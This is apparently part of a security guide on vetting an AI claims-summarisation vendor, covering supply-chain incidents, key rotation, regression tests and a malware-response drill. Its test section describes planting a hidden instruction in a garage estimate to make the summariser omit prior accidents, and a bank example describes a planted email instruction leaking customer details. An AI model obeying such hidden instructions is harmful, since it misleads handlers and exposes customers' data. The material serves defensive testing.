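| Test | Can we try it on our own documents? | A trial account with the live settings | A demonstration with the vendor's documents | Doesn't buy without a trial |
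| Limit access | Which permissions can the tool do without? | "It needs only the files you upload" | "It needs your whole archive" | Refuses the permission and sees what stops working |
| Decide | Who signs, and on what conditions? | A named manager, with conditions in the contract | "Security approved it" | Approves, sets conditions, runs a trial or declines |
| Reopen | What would make us look again? | A list of events and a date | "We review annually" | Names the person who watches for them |

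### Listing and ranking the parts

A vendor's first list of components usually leaves some out. To produce the handler's summary, the product may also use filters on inputs and outputs, a database of embeddings, and a program that chooses which passages fit into the model's input. The Coalition for Secure AI counts all of these as parts of the supply chain, and warns that a compromised embedding database could leak information between customers who share it. The insurer should therefore ask whether its documents share a database with other insurers' documents.

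A part ranks high if it receives claims or holds a key to something that does. It ranks medium if it can change or stop the summaries but can't send claims anywhere, and low if it handles only data such as staff contact details.

| Part | Rank | Main danger | Evidence the insurer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | High | Receives every letter and may change overnight | Retention and training terms in writing, and the insurer's own tests |
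| AI gateway | High | Holds the model keys | The exact version on a given date, from the vendor's records |
| Vendor's program and cloud host | High | Store claims | An auditor's report that covers the tool, and a deletion deadline |
| Search model | Medium | Finds the wrong policy clauses | Repository, revision, format and hash, and a test with known clauses |
| Claim documents | Medium | Contain hidden instructions | The insurer's own tests |
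| Service that counts website visits | Low | Leaks staff names and email addresses | The company's name |

The rank determines how much evidence to ask for and is not an estimate of how likely trouble is. A large cloud host ranks high but has its auditors' reports ready to send. A start-up with the same access should get the same questions, even though it will find them harder to answer.

RockCyber advises labelling each important answer as verified, partly verified or only asserted by the vendor, so that anyone reading the file after an incident can see which risks the buyer knowingly took. This is good advice, but in RockCyber's example a financial company marks "no training on our data" as verified because the promise will be in the contract. A clause makes the promise enforceable, but it doesn't show that the vendor keeps it. The insurer would do better to label such answers "promised".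 It can accept a promise about a high-ranking part when nothing better exists, as with the model provider's deletion of old claims, but it should then send that part as little data as possible.

### The gateway, the search model and the hosted service

The vendor runs the gateway, so the insurer can't inspect it, but it can usefully ask something the vendor can answer only from its records, such as which version of LiteLLM it was running at noon UTC on 21 October 2026. An acceptable answer would be "1.106.2, and here is that week's lock file". The insurer shouldn't settle for "We were not affected", which may only mean that nobody looked. If the vendor can't find out, the insurer should ask it to replace every key in the gateway, and should expect an equally slow answer in the next attack.

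The insurer should also ask who can reach the gateway and who can read its logs. LiteLLM fixed a flaw in version 1.84.0 that could let strangers use the gateway's management functions without a key, but only in certain configurations and only if they could reach the gateway over the network. In March 2026 LiteLLM found that some customers' custom filters had caused keys to appear in plain text in the gateway's logs, so staff who could read the logs could also read the keys. An acceptable answer is that only the vendor's own program can connect to the gateway and only a few named people can read its logs. If many more people can read them, the insurer should make restricting that access a condition of purchase.

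The evidence is much better for the search model, because anyone can download the same file. The insurer should ask the vendor for the file's repository, revision, hash and format, which should be a safe one such as safetensors. "It's from Hugging Face" is too vague an answer, because it could describe any of three million repositories. A technician can download that revision and compare the hash in a few minutes. A claims handler can then write 30 questions, each with a policy clause that the search should find, and count how often the tool finds it. These checks don't show that the vendor's computers run the same file. But if the computer that runs the search model has no internet connection, even a malicious file can't send claims to anyone directly.

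The insurer can't examine the files behind the hosted service, which includes the vendor's program and the model API, so it has to rely on contracts, auditors' reports and its own tests. The most revealing question to ask the vendor is how the insurer would find out that the model had changed. A good vendor records the model's name with every summary and passes on news of changes within a working day. A vendor that answers "we improve the product continuously" is telling the insurer to expect changes without notice. The insurer can still buy the tool, but should then repeat its tests every month.

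### Tests that need no view inside

Marker data can reveal some leaks. The insurer invents a few claimants with unusual names, gives each a new email address that it uses nowhere else, and uploads their claims. If advertising arrives at one of the addresses, somebody has passed the data on. The insurer can also ask the vendor for a second trial account, set up as a different customer, and search there for the invented names. Finding one means the product mixes customers' data, and the insurer should stop the trial that day. After deleting the invented claims, the insurer can wait until the promised deletion deadline and then ask for an export of everything the vendor still holds.

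If nothing turns up, the insurer has learned little. A thief may never write to the address, and a provider that keeps text too long but doesn't use it leaves no sign. Asking a later model about the invented claimants is also a weak test of whether the provider trained on the text, because a model rarely memorises a document that appeared only once in its training data.

A decoy key is a more sensitive kind of marker. It looks like a real cloud credential but gives no access, and the cloud company's logs trigger an alert when anyone tries to use it. In October, a decoy on an infected machine might have exposed the theft the same afternoon, when the attacker began trying the stolen Amazon credentials that Martin reported. Only the vendor can put a decoy on the gateway's server, but the insurer can put others in its own systems.

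For the next test, the insurer runs the same set of claims through the tool after every model change. A handler chooses 200 old claims, removes the names, and writes down which exclusions each summary should mention. That takes several days, but a program can then check most later summaries against the list. Because the tool's answers are partly random, the insurer should run the set twice before signing to see how many results change even when the model stays the same. It should also keep the list secret, or the vendor could adjust the tool to pass.

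Using the same claims each time makes a decline easier to detect. If a new model is as good as the old one, a result that changes is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose 12 summaries have become wrong and 3 have become right. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time, so the new model is probably worse. The insurer should then ask the vendor to restore the old model, or have handlers read the originals until the vendor has fixed the problem.

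Instructions hidden in documents are easy to test too. A technician takes a claim whose police report mentions an earlier accident, then adds an instruction to the garage's estimate, in white text on a white background, to leave out earlier accidents. The handler compares the summaries produced with and without the added line. Other versions can put the instruction in a scanned picture, a foreign language or a quoted email. The summary should still mention the accident, and preferably the product should also warn about the odd sentence. If 60 attempts all fail to change the summary, the success rate for similar attempts is probably below 5%, though a fraudster with time to experiment may find one that works better.

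RockCyber suggests running the same test during a trial, with instructions planted in customers' emails, because otherwise the buyer must rely on the vendor's claim that its filters work. In its example, a tool drafts replies to a bank's customers, and a planted instruction could put one customer's details into a reply to another. The company therefore forbids staff to approve any draft that contains an account number the customer didn't supply. The insurer could have a program reject every summary that mentions a policy number that isn't in the claim.

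The last test is a review of access tokens. An administrator lists the outside applications connected to the insurer's email, documents and customer records. For each one, the administrator asks who approved it, what it may do, when it was last active, and what would stop working without it. It is acceptable for a scheduling tool to read one calendar, but access to all files, approved by someone who has left, is a concern in any application. The administrator should cancel tokens that nobody can explain. For the rest, a technician can use a test account to try something the application shouldn't be able to do, such as opening an old claim, because actual permissions sometimes go further than the description. The claims tool needs no token because handlers upload files by hand, but it would need one to import claims automatically if the vendor later offers that.

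### Why limits matter most where inspection fails

Expected loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by its size. Inspection mostly helps a buyer estimate the chance. A buyer can learn little about the chance of an incident involving a model's weights or a provider's internal network, but can still reduce its size. Suppose the insurer uploads 1,000 claims a day and the vendor deletes them after 30 days. A thief who copies everything gets at most 30,000 claims. If the tool also has a token that gives access to an archive of three million claims, the thief can get a hundred times as many. The insurer can therefore see that withholding the token is worth some inconvenience without knowing how likely a theft is.

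The vendor should use a separate key for each product, and different keys for testing and live work. The October malware copied every model provider's key from the gateway's database. Separate keys would not have prevented this, but the vendor could have seen from the provider's records which key the thief was using and cancelled it without stopping its other products.

Spending limits protect against thieves who run up a bill, and against ordinary mistakes. According to LiteLLM, between 4 and 10 July 2026 two versions of its gateway broke the mechanism that discounts text already sent by Claude Code, a programming tool. The fault affected customers who reached Claude through one of Amazon's interfaces, and their daily spending rose to two or three times the usual amount. The answers stayed correct, so testing them would not have revealed the fault. An alarm at one and a half times normal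 spending would probably have gone off on the first day. A hard limit should be higher than the alarm, because it stops the service, and a thief could use that to cause an outage.

A gateway server also rarely needs to contact the whole internet. According to Park's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary for Korean programmers, the October malware sent the data it stole to litellm.dev, which somebody had registered on 13 October to look like LiteLLM's own address. If the server could connect only to the model providers' addresses, the malware would still have run but could not have sent the data there. A list of blocked addresses would not have helped, because litellm.dev was only eight days old.

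Human approval is worthwhile for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as rejecting a claim or paying a large one, but only if the person sees more than the model's answer. For claims with injuries, or above a certain amount, the handler should therefore read the original documents. The insurer could check one in fifty of the rest at random. If a hidden fault affected the 40 claims a year that come from one garage, those checks would have only a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of including at least one of them in a year. The handler would still have to recognise that the omission was more than an ordinary mistake.

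### The decision and what reopens it

Most published guidance doesn't say when to reject a vendor, so the insurer has to set its own limits before it sees the answers. It might decline any tool that handles claims if the vendor:

- can't name every company that receives the text
- trains on claims and won't agree to stop
- won't commit to a deletion deadline
- refuses a trial on the insurer's own documents
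- can't find out which version of a high-ranking component it ran on a given day.

The list is partly arbitrary, and a manager should be able to override it in writing, with an end date. RockCyber also treats training on customers' sensitive data without an exception as a reason to stop.

Suppose the vendor of the claims tool meets all five conditions, but 3 of the 60 hidden instructions work. The insurer could approve a sixty-day trial for motor claims without injuries, with no access token, and require handlers to look up earlier accidents themselves. If the vendor hasn't fixed the problem by the end of the trial, the insurer can keep the tool for simple claims or drop it. Because a promise in a salesperson's email is easily forgotten, RockCyber insists that the conditions go into the contract.

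For the highest risk level, RockCyber recommends a review every quarter. If the vendor gives no notice, a change would then go unreviewed for six or seven weeks on average. The insurer should therefore reopen the decision at once after certain events, but it needs to repeat only the steps they affect. If the model changes, the insurer should rerun the tests with the fixed set of claims and the hidden instructions. A new company in the chain needs a rank and evidence, and a new permission needs the token review. After a takeover of the vendor, a breach or a government order against the model provider, the decision should go back to the manager who signed. The quarterly review is still useful for finding changes that nobody announced, such as a new "summarise" button in another program.

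### Which measures would have helped?

The table covers each incident from the position of those it harmed: LiteLLM's users, people who downloaded Mir2k's models, Drift's customers, Vercel, OpenAI's API customers and the users of Claude. "Reduced" means a shorter incident or less harm.

| Incident | Check files, pin versions, wait to update | Narrow permissions | Approved network addresses only | Approval of new tools | Tested fallback | List of parts and keys |
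|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, March and October | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | No effect | No effect | Reduced |
| Mir2k's chat templates | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | No effect | Reduced |
| Stolen Drift tokens | No effect | Reduced | Reduced | No effect | No effect | Reduced |
| Context.ai and Vercel | No effect | Reduced | Unclear | Prevented | No effect | Reduced |
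| Mixpanel | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduced |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduced | Reduced |
| US government's ban on Claude | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduced, if from another provider | Reduced |

These are judgements in hindsight, and some depend on how well an organisation carries out the measure. For example, requiring administrator approval would not have prevented the Vercel incident if the administrator approved every request. Pinning works best against malicious files but would not have helped in the other five incidents, so a company that only uses hosted services should start with permissions. A list of parts and keys prevents nothing by itself, but it would have helped in all seven cases by letting people act faster, which they can practise.

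### A drill: 104 minutes of malware

The October attack makes a good exercise because its details are public. In the exercise, someone tells the team at 14:00 UTC that version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM was malicious and PyPI offered it from 11:39 to 13:23. The team has to work out which systems installed it and which keys to replace. The exercise suits the vendor of the claims tool, or any organisation that runs its own AI programs.

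A search limited to those 104 minutes would miss some systems. Park reports that the malicious Docker images were available from 11:46 until 13:51 in GitHub's store and until 14:20 in Docker's. A company's internal copy of PyPI may also keep supplying a release after PyPI has removed it. The team should therefore search for the version as well as the time.

If the team has SBOMs, it searches those first, then the build logs. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that search a company's GitHub or GitLab build logs for the compromised versions. Anyone who reuses the scripts for another attack has to change the versions, the date and the hours. The hours need correcting even for March, because the scripts' search window ends at 12:44 UTC and, according to PyPI, the malware was available until about 13:11.

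Other packages install LiteLLM, so searching only for projects that ask for it by name can miss some that use it. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists several packages that installed it in March, including DSPy and Guardrails. Comet, which makes software for AI developers, responded by checking the builds of all its projects.

The team should check laptops and long-running servers next. In March LiteLLM told users to check their version with the command "pip show litellm". In October that command could have started the malware, since pip is a Python program and the malware ran whenever Python started. The team should take the machine off the network and look for the malicious files with an ordinary file search. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists three of them (cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py) and a marker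 file that the malware left after its first run. The marker shows that the malware ran, but it may be missing even if the malware did run, because many computers empty their temporary folder when they restart. Park advises deleting the malicious files before installing a clean version. The team should save copies first if it wants to investigate.

An organisation shouldn't take a machine off the list because of one clean scan either. The GCVE entry includes an automated Amazon Inspector report, dated eight days after the attack, that found nothing malicious in version 1.107.0.

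The malware encrypted the secrets it sent, so nobody can tell from recorded network traffic which ones they were. The team has to assume it took everything it could access.

| Infected machine | Keys to replace |
|---|---|
| Gateway server | All model providers' keys in the gateway's database, the database password, the server's cloud credentials |
| Build machine | GitHub and publishing tokens, cloud keys, any other secret the build could read |
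| Programmer's laptop | Passwords saved in the browser, login keys for other machines, cloud logins, tokens from AI coding tools |

(Other malware can require less work. The malicious mistralai release ran only when a program loaded it, so LiteLLM advised replacing keys only where someone had both installed and loaded it.)

The order matters because the attacker was trying Amazon credentials by about 16:10, which leaves the team a little over two hours. The team should replace cloud credentials and publishing tokens first, since a thief can use them to reach other systems. For those, it should cancel the old key at once and accept an interruption. For a model key with a spending limit, it can create the new key first and switch over without interruption. Somebody then tries each old key to check that it no longer works. That check takes seconds, and LiteLLM would have avoided the October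 attack, or at least this route to it, if anyone had tried the leaked master key in May.

A team that doesn't know which keys a machine could access has to replace all of them. LiteLLM chose to do this. Jensen and Wang say it was revoking every token for every internal system and outside service, and had temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation.

In the insurer's version of the drill, the insurer asks the vendor whether it ran the version in question, whether that version could reach the insurer's claims, and whether the vendor has replaced the keys. If the vendor holds a token for one of the insurer's systems, the insurer should cancel it without waiting for the reply. Either team should record how long each answer took. It is also worth running the drill once while the person who normally knows the answers is on holiday.

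### A version for two days and no AI specialist

A small team can leave out most of the testing and keep the limits on access. RockCyber points out that such a team can rely on others' evidence for anything that needs deep knowledge of models, and shouldn't spend the full procedure on a low-risk tool. One security or IT person and one claims handler could divide the work like this:

- The week before: send the vendor the questions behind the five rejection rules, since the answers won't arrive in a day.
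- Day one: list the parts, rank them, read the scope of the auditor's report, and review the access tokens.
- Day two: run 20 old claims without names, add hidden instructions to ten of them, set the limits on access and spending, and write down the decision and the events that reopen it.

A test on 20 claims has an 88% chance of revealing a fault that affects one claim in ten, but only a 33% chance of revealing one that affects one in fifty. The team should therefore treat the tool as untested for rare problems and have handlers read the originals of expensive claims. The team can reuse the 20 claims whenever the model changes. If the vendor hasn't answered the questions by the second evening, the team can still allow the tool for documents without personal data.

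### Are ordinary vendor checks enough?

Many security managers would say that the claims tool is hosted software, which the insurer already knows how to buy. The incidents largely support this view, because nearly every measure in the incident table is older than language models. A company that doesn't yet review access tokens or keep a list of its suppliers should start with those, which would help more than a long questionnaire about AI.

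RockCyber disagrees, arguing that an ordinary review misses four things: whether the vendor trains on the data, whether the model resists hidden instructions, who is responsible for its mistakes, and what happens when it changes. The first and third seem less new than RockCyber suggests, because a careful privacy review already asks what a vendor does with personal data, and a good contract already says who is responsible for errors. But an ordinary review doesn't test for an instruction hidden in a garage's estimate, and an auditor's report from last year can't show that the summaries got worse in June. RockCyber recommends keeping the existing review, adding the AI part, and cutting duplicate questions about infrastructure. A buyer with decent ordinary checks would mainly be adding the tests with the fixed set of claims and hidden instructions, and a few questions about models.

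The full assessment has a moderate cost of roughly $4,900, based on 65 hours of work at $75 an hour. About 33 of those hours go on checking 200 summaries at ten minutes each. The two-day version takes two people a combined 32 hours and costs $2,400. If a serious incident would cost the insurer $500,000, lowering the chance of one by one percentage point would cover the cost of the full assessment. The insurer would need to do much of the checking anyway to find out whether the tool is any good.

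It is hard to say whether assessments lower the risk, because no study seems to compare buyers who assessed their AI vendors with buyers who didn't. There is better evidence for individual measures. PyPI estimates that at least half of LiteLLM installations in March escaped the malware because they didn't take the newest version. Most of those users had probably pinned the version for convenience, long before the attack.
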